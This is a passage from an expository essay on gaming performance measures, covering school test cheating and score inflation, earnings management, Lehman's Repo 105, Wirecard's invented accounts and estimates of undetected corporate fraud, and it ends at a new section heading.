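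Coaching and cheating can be hard to tell apart because they can produce the same answer sheets. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, noticed that in many Chicago classrooms almost every pupil ended a multiple-choice test with a long string of the same letter. The test had no penalty for guessing, so teachers may have told pupils to fill in any blanks this way, which many people would call sensible advice. Or the teachers may have filled in the blanks themselves afterwards.

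A school can also raise its average by keeping its weakest pupils from taking the test, as in the non-causal cobra effect. Jacob and Levitt cite research showing that schools under pressure placed more pupils in special education, and that schools were especially likely to suspend disruptive pupils during test periods.

A school rated on how many pupils pass has reason to concentrate on those near the pass mark. In a 2010 study of Chicago pupils, Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach found that two rounds of accountability reform had raised scores in the middle of the range, while the weakest pupils did no better than before. The pupils in the middle may well have learned more, but even if all their scores were accurate, the pass rate would still exaggerate the progress of the school as a whole.

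### Comparing one test with another

In the late 1980s John Cannell, a doctor, reported that almost every American state claimed to score above the national average. This was possible because the "average" came from a sample of pupils chosen by the test's publisher, often years earlier. But his finding also raised the suspicion that schools were teaching to the test.

In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (1991), Koretz, Linn and colleagues studied this in a large, poor, urban school district that published every school's results. The district used one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986, then switched to another with a similar format. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 third-grade pupils in 36 schools. They measured results in grade equivalents, where 3.7 is the national average for third-graders in spring and 0.1 is one month of a ten-month school year.

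| Mathematics test | Median school's result |
|---|---|
| Old test, 1986 | 4.25 |
| New test, 1987 | 3.7 |
| New test, 1990 | 4.3 |
| Old test given again, 1990 | 3.8 |

Scores dropped by about half a school year when the district changed tests, then recovered as teachers got used to the new one. Over the same period, performance on the old test fell by about four months. With up-to-date national averages, the old test's 1990 figure would be 3.7, six months below the new test's. Five of the 36 schools did at least a year worse on the old test than on the new one, and one of those did more than three years worse.

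Pupils might have tried less hard on a test that did not count. To check this, Koretz and colleagues gave about 135 pupils another version of the current test, with different questions, and their scores were within a month of the official ones. This suggests that low effort was not the cause, and that teachers had prepared pupils for a type of test rather than for particular questions. It doesn't settle either point, because the pupils had taken the official test a few weeks earlier and that practice could have made up for lower effort. A change in the pupil population is an unlikely explanation, since the schools' average share of minority pupils hardly changed.

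About 750 pupils took both tests in 1990. In mathematics, the median pupil was at the 67th national percentile on the new test and the 51st on the old one. The difference in reading was much smaller, with the median pupil at the 42nd percentile on the new test and the 38th on the old one. The researchers also wrote a test with open-ended questions and adjusted for its difficulty using results from two other districts. In mathematics, pupils scored seven months lower on this test than on the official one, and in reading they scored three months lower.

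Richard Phelps objects in *Source of Lake Wobegon* that neither the district nor the tests were identified, and blames inflated scores on lax security instead of high stakes. The secrecy does prevent anyone from checking the results, though the district would probably not have taken part without it. The researchers showed that performance did not carry over well from one test to another. Their evidence that high stakes were the cause is weaker, because they did not repeat an old test in a similar district where little depended on the scores.

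A larger comparison comes from Texas, where pupils in the 1990s had to pass a state test, the TAAS, to graduate from high school. The state also judged teachers and principals partly by the results. The rapid rise in scores became known as the "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared it with results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples pupils across the country. Schools had little reason to prepare for NAEP, because it produced no results for individual schools or pupils.

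The researchers measured gains in standard deviations, a unit that allows comparisons between tests. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on NAEP rose by 0.13 for white pupils in Texas and 0.15 for pupils of colour, much as they did in the rest of the country. On the TAAS, the gains for different groups ranged from 0.31 to 0.49. In fourth-grade mathematics, Texas pupils gained 0.25 to 0.43 on NAEP between 1992 and 1996, clearly more than pupils nationally but less than on the TAAS.

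In fourth-grade reading, the score gap between black and white pupils also grew slightly on NAEP but shrank on the TAAS. In 1998 it was one standard deviation on NAEP and about half that on the TAAS. Part of the reason may be that the TAAS was too easy for the best pupils, whose scores had no room to rise. But that would have made the overall TAAS gains smaller, so it cannot explain why they were several times the gains on NAEP.

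Klein and colleagues thought narrow preparation was a plausible cause but did not test this directly. Texas published the questions after each exam, and the next year's questions looked similar. Schools also excluded more pupils with disabilities and held more pupils back a grade, which may have inflated even the NAEP gains. Some of the difference could be legitimate, since the TAAS followed the Texas curriculum and NAEP did not.

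They also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. The schools' average scores on these tests were closely correlated, at 0.71 to 0.88, but the correlation between their averages on the TAAS mathematics test and on another mathematics test was only 0.02. Chance could easily move a correlation among 20 schools by 0.4, but probably not by enough to explain a gap this large. The schools all came from one part of the state, and the researchers warned against generalising from them.

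The paper appeared two weeks before the 2000 presidential election, in which Texas governor George W. Bush was a candidate. It seemed to contradict an earlier report from the same research organisation, RAND, and Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* compared the two. In the earlier report, David Grissmer's team had found that Texas pupils did better on NAEP than pupils from similar backgrounds elsewhere. That finding is compatible with inflated TAAS scores, because a state can have good schools and still overstate how fast they are improving.

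Chicago had a similar discrepancy. Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago* summarises research by Brian Jacob, who found that scores on Chicago's official test rose sharply after the city introduced penalties for poor results in 1996, but that younger pupils made no matching gains on a low-stakes state test.

### Altered answers

Jacob and Levitt looked for outright cheating by Chicago teachers and administrators in the answers that pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave between 1993 and 2000. One sign of cheating is a jump in scores that disappears the following year. They ranked classes from 0 to 1 by how much their pupils gained, then calculated

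SCORE = (rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)²

A class that ranks 0.95 one year and 0.10 the next gets 0.90 + 0.81 = 1.71. If a good teacher produced the first gain, the pupils might make ordinary progress the next year and rank 0.50, giving 0.90 + 0.25 = 1.15.

Another sign is an unlikely pattern of answers. For example, half of a weak class may give identical correct answers to the last five questions, which are usually the hardest. Pupils may also get hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

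Each sign can occur by chance, and in most classes the two were only slightly related. But among the classes with the most suspicious answers, a far larger share had scores that jumped and then fell back than this slight relationship would produce. Jacob and Levitt attributed the excess to cheating, which they estimated occurred in at least 4% to 5% of classrooms each year. They could not tell whether someone had altered the answer sheets, given pupils the answers or taught from a stolen copy of the exam.

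The true figure is probably higher. When the researchers simulated cheating by correcting six answers for half the pupils in a class, their method detected it less than 60% of the time. It wrongly flagged only 2% of simulated good teachers whose classes made the same gains.

In 2002 the school system let them check their method by retesting more than 100 classrooms under controlled conditions, a few weeks after the official test. The table gives each group's average gain since the previous spring, in the test's standard score points.

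| Classes | Reading, official test | Reading, retest | Mathematics, official test | Mathematics, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and large gains | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains and ordinary answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| All Chicago classes | 14.3 | not retested | 16.9 | not retested |

Classes with suspicious answers and large gains lost more than half their reading gain within weeks, while classes with ordinary answers kept theirs. In the second row, cheating seems to have made a poor year look average.

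Teachers cheated more when they had more to gain. From 1996, Chicago put a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached the national norm in reading, and made pupils in some grades repeat the year if they scored too low. By the strictest definition of cheating, teachers cheated on 1.1% of class tests. In classes one standard deviation below average, one policy raised this rate by 0.43 percentage points and the other by 0.65. Neither had a significant effect on the rate in classes one standard deviation above average, which were in little danger of penalties.

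Cheating was also more common where it was easier. Cheating was 65% less likely in classes with pupils from more than one grade, where a teacher would have had to alter answers to two different tests. It was about 50% more likely when teachers supervised their own pupils.

### Generous marking

In New York, teachers raised pupils' scores to the pass mark even when the teachers themselves seem to have gained nothing from it. Pupils take Regents exams in several subjects to graduate from high school, and for many years their own schools' teachers marked the papers. The most important pass marks were 55 and 65 out of 100. In English, pupils were five times as likely to get 65 as 64, and in history 14 times as likely, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Education.

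Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, measured this bunching in New York City. They fitted a smooth curve to the marks teachers had no reason to change, used it to predict how many pupils should have received each mark near the threshold, and compared the prediction with the actual numbers. Between 2004 and 2010, teachers lifted about 6% of all marks in the core subjects over a pass mark, or 44% of the marks that would otherwise have fallen just short.

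Bunching does not usually show how people reached a threshold, but these pupils could not have aimed for it because they did not know how points on the paper would convert into a final mark. The effects of changes in the marking rules also suggested that teachers were responsible. Schools had been required to re-mark mathematics and science papers that fell just below 65. In June 2010, teachers inflated between 62% and 73% of the marks just below that threshold. The state banned this re-marking in 2011, and the share fell to between 13% and 17%. In 2012, teachers from other schools marked the papers from about half the city's high schools. Inflation almost disappeared at those schools but continued at 12% in the others.

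Dee and colleagues conclude that an important motive for inflating marks was to spare pupils the consequences of narrowly failing. Pressure on schools does not explain the inflation. Teachers inflated 60% of the marks just below a threshold in 2001 and 2002, before the federal government and the city began rating schools on these results, and 42% between 2008 and 2010. In an experiment that offered some schools bonuses for better results, those schools inflated slightly fewer marks than the others. Removing teachers' own rewards would therefore probably not have stopped them.

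Lifting a mark over the threshold raised pupils' chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points, but lowered their chance of taking the courses and exams for a more advanced diploma by about 10 points. Dee and colleagues suggest that the higher marks helped pupils who might have dropped out, and that stronger pupils moved on without mastering the basics.

### When incentives produced learning

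Some rewards for test scores have led to real learning. In an experiment that Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman reported in 2011, randomly chosen primary schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh offered teachers bonuses for raising their pupils' scores. After two years, pupils in these schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language than pupils in other schools.

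The researchers designed the tests to detect shallow learning. Some questions resembled textbook exercises, while others tested the same ideas in an unfamiliar form. Pupils in the bonus schools did better on both kinds, and in science and social studies, for which teachers received no bonus. Teachers were absent as often as before, but when present they set more work and gave extra classes and practice tests. Some of this was test preparation, and pupils evidently learned from it.

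A similar experiment in Kenya was less encouraging. Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer reported in 2010 that teachers who could win prizes for exam results held more preparation sessions but did not set more homework or change how they taught. Their pupils' scores rose during the programme, but the advantage disappeared after it ended.

Macartney, McMillan and Petronijevic (2018) found in *Teacher Performance and Accountability Incentives* that the same North Carolina teachers raised scores more when the state strengthened its incentives. They estimate that this extra effort also raised pupils' scores in later years. A trick that worked on only one year's questions would not have raised later scores, but skill at taking similar tests might have.

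The best evidence on lasting effects comes from Texas in the 1990s, where Klein and colleagues had found such inflated gains. A 2016 study by David Deming and three colleagues followed high school pupils there into adulthood. Pupils at schools in danger of the lowest rating scored higher on the state test and were later more likely to complete a four-year degree. They also earned more at age 25, which a test trick would be unlikely to cause.

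By contrast, pressure on schools that were close to earning one of the better ratings brought no overall benefit, and their low-scoring pupils ended up with less education and lower earnings. These schools had placed more of their weak pupils in special education, which kept those pupils' scores out of the rating.

Private coaching for the SAT, an American university admissions test, also seems to raise scores less than its sellers promise. In a 1999 study, Donald Powers and Donald Rock surveyed more than 4,000 test-takers, about 500 of whom had attended coaching courses. After adjusting for differences between coached and uncoached students, they estimated that coaching added roughly 10 points to the verbal score and 20 to the mathematics score, each on a scale from 200 to 800.

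### Reconciling the evidence

The SAT result is compatible with substantial score inflation, because it measures only the advantage of coached pupils over the others. Pupils who do not pay for a course can still work through practice tests at home or at school. If this raised everyone's score by 50 points, comparing the two groups would not show the increase, just as a search engine's ranking stays the same when every shop buys 20 links. The effects of a course lasting a few weeks are also weak evidence of what a school can do by rearranging lessons for a whole year.

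The findings from Texas can also both be true. In the last row of the worked example, knowledge rises by 15 percentage points and the score by 50. A study of later earnings would detect the 15 points of learning, and a comparison with a second test would detect most of the inflation. Texas fourth-graders' mathematics results fit this pattern. Their gains on NAEP were well above the national average but smaller than their gains on the TAAS.

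Deming and colleagues' results also suggest that schools choose the easiest way to reach their target. A school threatened with the lowest rating may have had too many failing pupils to exempt them all, and so had to teach them, while a school just short of a better rating could reach it by exempting a few. This matches Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, in which a student studies only if no easier combination of actions produces the same marks.

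It is harder to explain why the bonuses worked better in India than in Kenya. The unfamiliar questions in the Indian tests may have given teachers more reason to teach for understanding than to cram. But the schemes also differed in who received the money and how the organisers calculated it, so two experiments are not enough to isolate the reason.

An experiment that assigned incentives at random and then gave pupils a separate test with no consequences for anyone would measure both learning and score inflation. Neal (2011) argues in *The Design of Performance Pay in Education* that such tests measure achievement more reliably because they give teachers no reason to coach. The Indian experiment came close to this design, but the questions that showed deeper learning were part of the test that determined the bonuses.

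## How do misleading accounts pass an audit?

Company managers, like the New York teachers who marked their own pupils' papers, prepare the figures that others use to judge them. Investors want a true picture of the company and rely on a few numbers in its accounts, chiefly its profit and its leverage, the ratio of its assets to the owners' own money. They compare profit with well-known benchmarks, such as zero, last year's figure or stock market analysts' forecasts.

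### What an auditor checks

Profit is the revenue a company earned in a period minus the cost of earning it, whenever the cash changes hands. If a company delivers a machine in December and the customer pays in March, the sale counts towards December's profit. Accountants call the difference between profit and cash flow "accruals":

profit = cash flow + accruals

Without accruals, a company that paid for a factory this year would appear to make a huge loss now and large profits for the next twenty years. But accruals require estimates of how long the factory will last, how many customers will never pay and how many machines will need repairs under warranty. Honest accountants can disagree about all of these.

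An auditor is an outside accounting firm that tests a sample of a company's records and gives an opinion on its accounts. A clean opinion means the auditor has "reasonable assurance" that the accounts follow the accounting rules and contain no material misstatement. A misstatement is material if it is large enough to affect an investor's decisions. Burgstahler and Chuk (2014), in *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?*, note that auditors often set this threshold as a percentage of expected profit, sales or assets.

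Auditors tolerate errors below a set limit, and an error within that limit can be enough to lift profit past a benchmark such as a forecast. Suppose a company with 500 million shares expects to earn $1.90 a share, or $950 million. An auditor who sets the limit at 5% of profit will tolerate errors of up to $47.5 million, but $5 million is enough to add a cent to earnings per share. In 1999 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) warned auditors that even a small error can be material if it turns a loss into a profit or hides a missed forecast.

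The company being audited pays the auditor. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and another $27 million for other services, so it could have lost a lot of money by quarreling with Enron. A later section covers experiments that changed auditors' incentives.

### Shifting estimates

Suppose a company sells £100 million of goods on credit every year, and the goods cost it £96 million. Customers fail to pay £5 million of what they owe, so the company loses £1 million a year. In the first year its managers estimate bad debts at only £3 million and report a profit of £1 million. An auditor may find a bad-debt rate of 3% as plausible as one of 5%.

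When those customers default in the second year, the company has to deduct the missing £2 million from that year's profit. To report another £1 million profit, the managers must now estimate bad debts on the new sales at only £1 million.

| Year | Estimated bad debts on new sales | Charge for last year's underestimate | Reported profit | True profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £3m | none | £1m | −£1m |
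| 2 | £1m | £2m | £1m | −£1m |
| 3 | £0 | £4m | £0 | −£1m |
| 4 (honest estimate) | £5m | £5m | −£6m | −£1m |

By the third year, even an estimate of zero does not produce a profit. Shifting estimates only moves profit between years, so when the company returns to an honest estimate, it reports a loss of £6 million, and the four reported figures add up to the true total of −£4 million.

Managers know this. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) interviewed 20 finance chiefs for *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*. Most said that companies hope future growth will cover the shortfall, but they acknowledged that small adjustments can build up into a large write-off if business keeps getting worse. The method can work well for a company with one bad year, but that is also when investors least need a warning.

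### Changing the business

Managers can also raise profit by changing what the company does. Accounting rules usually treat research and advertising as costs of the year the company pays for them, so cutting them raises that year's profit. The resulting accounts are accurate, so the auditor has no error to correct.

Gerakos, Rabe and Resutek (2025), in *Distinguishing accruals-based from real-based earnings management*, give a simple model of the damage. They assume that the company was already spending the right amount. If it cuts spending by a fraction R of its assets, it loses sales the next year worth

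R × (1 + γR)

where γ measures how harmful the cuts are. Take a company with assets of £100 million and a γ of 10. If it cuts advertising by £1 million, it gains £1 million of profit this year and loses £1.1 million of sales next year, so the cut costs it £100,000 overall. A cut of £2 million costs it £400,000. As with the shop that bought links, doubling the manipulation quadruples its cost, although the shape of the curve is again an assumption.

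A factory can raise its profit by making goods that nobody has ordered. Suppose its rent and machinery cost £10 million a year and it sells a million units. If it makes only those million units, the whole £10 million counts against this year's profit. If it makes two million, accounting rules assign half the cost to the unsold stock, and profit rises by £5 million before any extra storage costs. Roychowdhury's *Earnings management through real activities manipulation* (2006) found signs of such actions among companies reporting small profits. Some of these companies might have been responding sensibly to their circumstances, but the results of further tests fitted deliberate loss avoidance better.

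Graham and colleagues surveyed 401 financial executives about what their companies might do, within the accounting rules, if profit looked likely to miss a target.

| Possible action near the end of the quarter | Executives who agreed |
|---|---|
| Cut spending on research, advertising or maintenance | 80% |
| Delay a new project, at a small sacrifice in value | 55% |
| Record revenue now if either quarter is justifiable | 40% |
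| Offer customers incentives to buy sooner | 39% |
| Draw on reserves set aside earlier | 28% |
| Change accounting assumptions | 8% |

In another question, executives considered a hypothetical project that would return 16% a year on capital costing 12%, but would reduce this quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share. On average, they put the chance of going ahead at 80% if their company would still meet the analysts' forecast, and at 59% if the project would make it miss by 10 cents. Separately, 78% said they would give up some value for smoother earnings.

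The executives said the share price and their own reputations were stronger motives than bonuses. One compared missing a target to seeing a cockroach, because investors assume there are hundreds more behind the walls. If everyone expects companies to find an extra cent when they need it, a company that doesn't seems to have serious hidden problems, so an honest manager may suffer for refusing to adjust anything.

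Companies can also lower the benchmark. About 81% of the executives gave analysts at least some earnings guidance, and most of those interviewed guided them to a number below the company's internal target.

These are answers to hypothetical questions, from about 10% of the people the researchers approached. Most answered in late 2003, soon after several accounting scandals, when admitting to a cut in advertising was probably easier than admitting to a doubtful estimate. The survey is therefore stronger evidence that managers will sacrifice value than it is of how often they choose each method. In *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2006) also claimed that companies destroy more value by chasing targets legally than investors lost in the recent high-profile frauds. Nobody can observe the projects that companies turned down, so this comparison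 is much less certain than the survey answers.

### Structuring a deal to fit a rule

The investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008. In the preceding months it had reduced its reported leverage with a transaction it called Repo 105.

In an ordinary repurchase agreement, or "repo", a bank sells bonds for cash and promises to buy them back a few days later at a slightly higher price. This is in effect a loan secured by the bonds, so the bank keeps the bonds on its balance sheet and records a debt for the cash. The lender usually asks for bonds worth a little more than the loan, perhaps $102 for every $100 lent.

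In a Repo 105, Lehman handed over bonds worth at least $105 for every $100 of cash it received. Under Lehman's reading of an American accounting rule, the cash was too little to guarantee that it could buy the bonds back, so it had given up control of them and could record a sale. Lehman used the cash to pay off other debts just before the end of the quarter. A few days later it borrowed again and bought the bonds back.

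If a bank has $25 billion of its own money and $400 billion of assets, its leverage is 16. If it sells $50 billion of the assets as bonds and uses the cash to repay debt, its reported leverage falls to 14, even though it has promised to buy back every bond.

Anton Valukas, the examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court, published these figures in 2010. They use Lehman's own measure, net leverage, which leaves out some low-risk assets.

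| End of quarter | Bonds removed through Repo 105 | Reported net leverage | Net leverage without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Lehman could not find an American law firm willing to confirm that these were true sales, so it obtained an opinion under English law and moved the bonds through its London subsidiary. The deals cost more than ordinary repos, and Lehman paid the extra to make its reported figures look better.

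Checking each entry against a rule will not expose a transaction designed to satisfy that rule. Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young (EY), knew about Repo 105 and gave a clean opinion on the 2007 accounts. Valukas concluded that the failure to disclose the practice was enough to support a legal claim against several executives and EY, whether or not Lehman had applied the accounting rule correctly. EY maintained that the accounts met the standards, and in 2015 it settled a lawsuit by New York's attorney general for $10 million without admitting wrongdoing.

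Repo 105 worked because Lehman published its leverage for only one day in each quarter. Other banks have responded to reporting dates more openly. In a 2015 paper using daily data from a large American repo market, Benjamin Munyan of the US Office of Financial Research found that banks from outside the United States withdrew an average of $170 billion at the end of each quarter, about a tenth of the market. Many of them had to report their leverage as it stood on that day, while American banks had to report averages.

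The withdrawals differ from Repo 105 because the banks actually shrank for a few days. But a regulator who wants to know how much risk a bank usually takes learns little from its safest day. In March 2024, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, was still concerned that some of the largest banks were shrinking at the end of the year to lower the score that determines their extra capital requirement. It proposed that they report averages over the year for that score instead of year-end figures.

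### Inventing records

Wirecard, a German payments company, claimed to earn much of its profit through partners that processed card payments in countries where it had no licence. It said trustees held the money from this business in accounts in Asia. In June 2020 it admitted that €1.9 billion of this money, about a quarter of its total assets, probably did not exist. It filed for insolvency a week after its auditor refused to approve its 2019 accounts.

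EY had given Wirecard clean opinions for about a decade. A standard test for cash is to write to the bank and ask how much is in the account. According to the Financial Times, EY failed for more than three years to get this confirmation directly from a Singapore bank that supposedly held up to €1 billion. It relied instead on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard itself. The money was later said to have moved to two banks in the Philippines, but both banks said that Wirecard was not a customer and that the account documents were false.

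Accountants can disagree about an estimate, but one reliable answer from the bank can expose an invented balance. People who fabricate accounts therefore have to control the evidence the auditor receives. They also tend to need further fabrications, because invented sales require invented customers, contracts and cash.

From early 2019, Financial Times journalists published evidence of false accounting at Wirecard. Germany's financial regulator responded by temporarily banning bets against the company's shares and filing a criminal complaint against two of the journalists. In April 2020 another accounting firm, KPMG, said after a special investigation that it could not confirm the partner business was real. EY had approved Wirecard's 2017 and 2018 accounts, but a Munich court declared both void in 2022.

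Wirecard's documents did not require AI, but image-generating models have since made some false records very easy to produce. AppZen, whose software checks expense claims, told the Financial Times in October 2025 that AI-generated receipts made up about 14% of the fraudulent documents it caught that September, compared with none a year earlier. Ramp, another software company, said its new tool had flagged more than $1 million of fraudulent invoices in 90 days. Both companies sell detection software and can count only what it catches. Their figures also concern employees cheating their employers, so they are weak evidence about company accounts.

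Auditors use AI too, for example to search all of a company's transactions for unusual entries when people could check only a sample. It is hard to tell how much this helps. In June 2025 the Financial Reporting Council, Britain's audit regulator, reported that the country's six largest audit firms were not formally measuring how their automated tools affected audit quality. At Wirecard, an answer from the bank would have been more useful than better software for inspecting documents. A later section covers companies that now write their reports with software readers in mind.

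### The missing small losses

If many companies adjust their profits to avoid reporting a loss, profits should bunch just above zero and leave a gap below it, as marks did around the pass mark in New York's exams. Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, found this pattern among American companies. They estimated that 30% to 44% of companies that would otherwise have made a small loss reported a profit. They also found unusually few small falls in profit from the year before, though this gap was less pronounced.

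To compare companies of different sizes, the researchers divided each company's profit by its stock market value. Durtschi and Easton (2005), in *Earnings Management?*, argued that this division could produce the gap by itself. Suppose one company earns a cent per share and another loses a cent. Investors usually pay less for companies that make losses, so the first share might cost $10 and the second $2. Dividing by the price gives a profit of 0.1% and a loss of 0.5%. The loss is now five times as far from zero as the profit, so a researcher who counts results within 0.3% of zero will include only the profit.

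They also objected that some samples leave out more companies on one side of zero than on the other, for example by including only companies that analysts follow. Durtschi and Easton (2009), in *Earnings Management?*, added evidence and concluded that other factors were probably the cause.

Burgstahler and Chuk replied that Durtschi and Easton had shown only that the gap disappears under a different method, not that the original method created it. When researchers count unadjusted profits in bands of equal width, the smallest companies dominate the count near zero. The median company in the smallest quarter of Burgstahler and Chuk's sample was worth $7.5 million, and in the largest quarter almost $2 billion. A band that suits small companies is far too narrow for large ones, which can move their profits by millions and so leave no visible gap in any one band. When Burgstahler and Chuk used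 wider bands for larger companies, without dividing profit by anything, the gap was clear in the upper three quarters of the sample. The evidence for the smallest companies was inconclusive.

Burgstahler was defending his own discovery, and choosing the width of the bands leaves room for judgement, so tests that do not depend on this choice are more persuasive. *The shapes of scaled earnings histograms are not due to scaling* examines reported earnings per share and compares matched pairs of companies to avoid selection problems. Burgstahler and Chuk cite it among several studies that found gaps in figures managers had reason to manipulate, but not in closely related figures they had little reason to care about. In one of these studies, published in 2007, John Jacob and Bjorn Jorgensen added up profits over four-quarter periods ending at different points in the year. The gap was strongest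 when the period matched the company's official financial year. Dividing by the share price should affect every four-quarter period in much the same way, so it cannot easily explain this difference.

The gap is therefore probably real, and incentives probably cause at least part of it. Like other bunching, the gap does not show which companies cheated or how. Gerakos and colleagues point out that researchers have still not found strong evidence linking it to suspicious accruals.

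### After the 2002 reform

Enron collapsed in late 2001, and the telecommunications company WorldCom followed in 2002. In July 2002 the United States passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which made chief executives and finance chiefs certify their companies' accounts. The act also created a board to oversee auditors and restricted the other services they could sell to the companies they audited.

Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson (2015), in *Evidence that the zero-earnings discontinuity has disappeared*, found that the gap below zero vanished from American annual accounts shortly after the reform and did not return. This is also evidence against Durtschi and Easton, since researchers were still dividing profits by share prices. But other things changed at about the same time. Chardonnens, Fiechter and Wallmeier (2022), in *The disappearance of the zero-earnings discontinuity*, consider whether the boom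 in internet companies or a gradual decline could explain the disappearance instead. During the boom, investors paid high prices for companies that had never made a profit, which gave managers less reason to avoid a small loss. The European Union introduced its own audit rules in 2006, but the gap there remained.

A smaller gap might also mean that managers had changed their methods. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2007), in *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, a paper published in its final form in 2008, studied 8,157 American companies between 1987 and 2005. They estimated the accruals that each company would normally have, using a formula fitted separately to each industry and year:

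accruals = k₁ + k₂ × (change in revenue) + k₃ × (property, plant and equipment)

In the full version, the researchers divide every term by the company's assets. They attribute whatever the formula does not explain to the managers' choices. If similar companies have accruals of 3% of assets and one company has 5%, the extra 2% counts as a sign of manipulation.

By this measure, manipulation through accruals rose steadily until 2002, especially in the two years before the reform, and then fell. Manipulation through real changes to the business, such as cutting spending or making too many goods, showed the opposite trend. After the reform, companies that only just reached a benchmark also relied less on accruals and more on real changes than similar companies had before it. Cohen and colleagues concluded that companies had switched to methods that were harder to detect but probably cost shareholders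 more. The likely reason, which a finance chief gave Graham and colleagues, is that auditors can question an accounting policy but cannot readily challenge an ordinary business decision.

The formula is a crude way to detect manipulation. A company that wins several large orders on credit will have unusual accruals without manipulating anything, and one that cuts research may have run out of good projects. Economic conditions also changed around 2002. *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?* (Pincus, Wu and Hwang, 2020) repeated the analysis and extended it beyond 2005. The results supported many of the conclusions, but the two trends depended on some choices of method, and companies seemed less inclined to replace one kind of manipulation with the other after the reform than before it.

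Gerakos and colleagues instead used the fact that both kinds of manipulation reduce later profits. An optimistic estimate lowers later accruals, as in the bad-debt example, while a cut in advertising lowers later cash flow. They looked at companies whose profits had risen slightly without any growth in sales. Those companies' later results best fitted a mixture of about 65% accrual manipulation and 35% real changes. Among companies that had just met a quarterly forecast, they found signs of accrual manipulation only, perhaps because it is hard to change a business in the last few weeks of a quarter.

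Some accounting researchers doubt that manipulation is common. Gerakos and colleagues cite Ray Ball, who asked in 2013 how academics could detect distortions from published figures when auditors with far better information apparently could not. This is a good reason to distrust large estimates from formulas like the one above, but a weaker objection to the survey, in which executives described what they would do themselves. The 169 finance chiefs surveyed later for *Earnings Quality* (Dichev, Graham and colleagues, 2013) thought that about 20% of companies misrepresented their performance in any given period, typically by around 10% of earnings per share. They were giving opinions about other companies, but they knew how accounts are prepared.

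### How much fraud goes undetected?

Most of the methods so far can be legal. Counting frauds is harder, because the successful ones do not appear in any record. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, start from a basic rule of probability:

P(fraud) = P(fraud and caught) / P(caught, given fraud)

Researchers can count the frauds that are detected but not all the frauds that are committed. To estimate the total, Dyck and colleagues used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large American companies, and in 2002 all of them had to find a new auditor. New auditors, journalists and investors then had strong reasons to look for frauds these companies had already begun.

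Suppose Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, and the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among them. If investigators found fraud at 3% of Andersen's clients and 1% of other companies, they must normally catch one fraud in three.

The actual ratio was 0.29 for frauds that auditors detected and 0.34 for corrected accounts. It was higher for broader measures, at 0.47 for all securities fraud and 0.52 for cases where the SEC acted. Dyck and colleagues took about a third as their best estimate and concluded that 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a margin of error from 7% to 14%. A larger share, 41%, misreport their accounts in some way more serious than a clerical error.

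"Fraud" here means alleged fraud, because companies settled these cases before a verdict and no court established intent. The researchers removed dismissed cases and small settlements from their main sample, but some of the remaining companies may have paid to end a lawsuit they could have won.

The extra scrutiny probably missed some frauds, so Dyck and colleagues call their 10% estimate a lower bound. But it could also be too high. If Andersen's clients had been one and a half times as likely to commit fraud as other companies, the detection rate would be a half instead of a third, and the estimate would fall below 7%. The researchers compared the two groups on eight measures from before the collapse and found no sign that Andersen's clients were significantly worse. Nervous new auditors may also have demanded corrections that other auditors would have considered unnecessary. The data come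 from the years around the internet boom, when fraud seems to have been unusually common, so the 10% may not apply today.

### What audits achieve

Published accounts include whatever corrections the auditor demanded, so the frauds and errors that an audit prevents are mostly invisible. Comparing audited and unaudited figures gives some idea of them. American companies publish results every quarter, but only the annual accounts need a full audit.

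*Prevalence of the Zero-Earnings Discontinuity in Quarterly Reported Earnings* (2025) compares audited annual accounts with unaudited quarterly figures between 1980 and 2020. Before the 2002 reform, both showed unusually few small losses, and the shortage was greater in the quarterly figures. Afterwards it disappeared from the annual accounts, while in the quarterly figures it shrank but lasted until 2013. This suggests that audits make it harder to turn a small loss into a small profit, and that the reform worked better where an auditor had to check the result. However, the comparison is not a controlled experiment, and the difference may partly reflect the greater guesswork in quarterly figures. It is also unclear why the quarterly shortage ended in 2013.

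The Andersen episode also suggests that auditors can find more when they have a reason to look. The accounting rules and most of the companies' records had not changed, but the new auditors wanted to protect their own reputations and didn't have to defend earlier audit opinions.

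## How much does manipulation grow when agents know the rule?

Lehman Brothers could plan Repo 105 because it knew which ratio investors watched, how accountants calculated it and on which day of the quarter it counted. A shop that wants to rise in Google's results knows much less. It can be fairly sure that links help, but has to guess how much, and learns mostly by changing its pages and watching what happens. If the two had the same gaming costs and as much to gain, we would expect the better-informed one to manipulate more, and a few studies have tried to measure how much more.

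### What an agent can know

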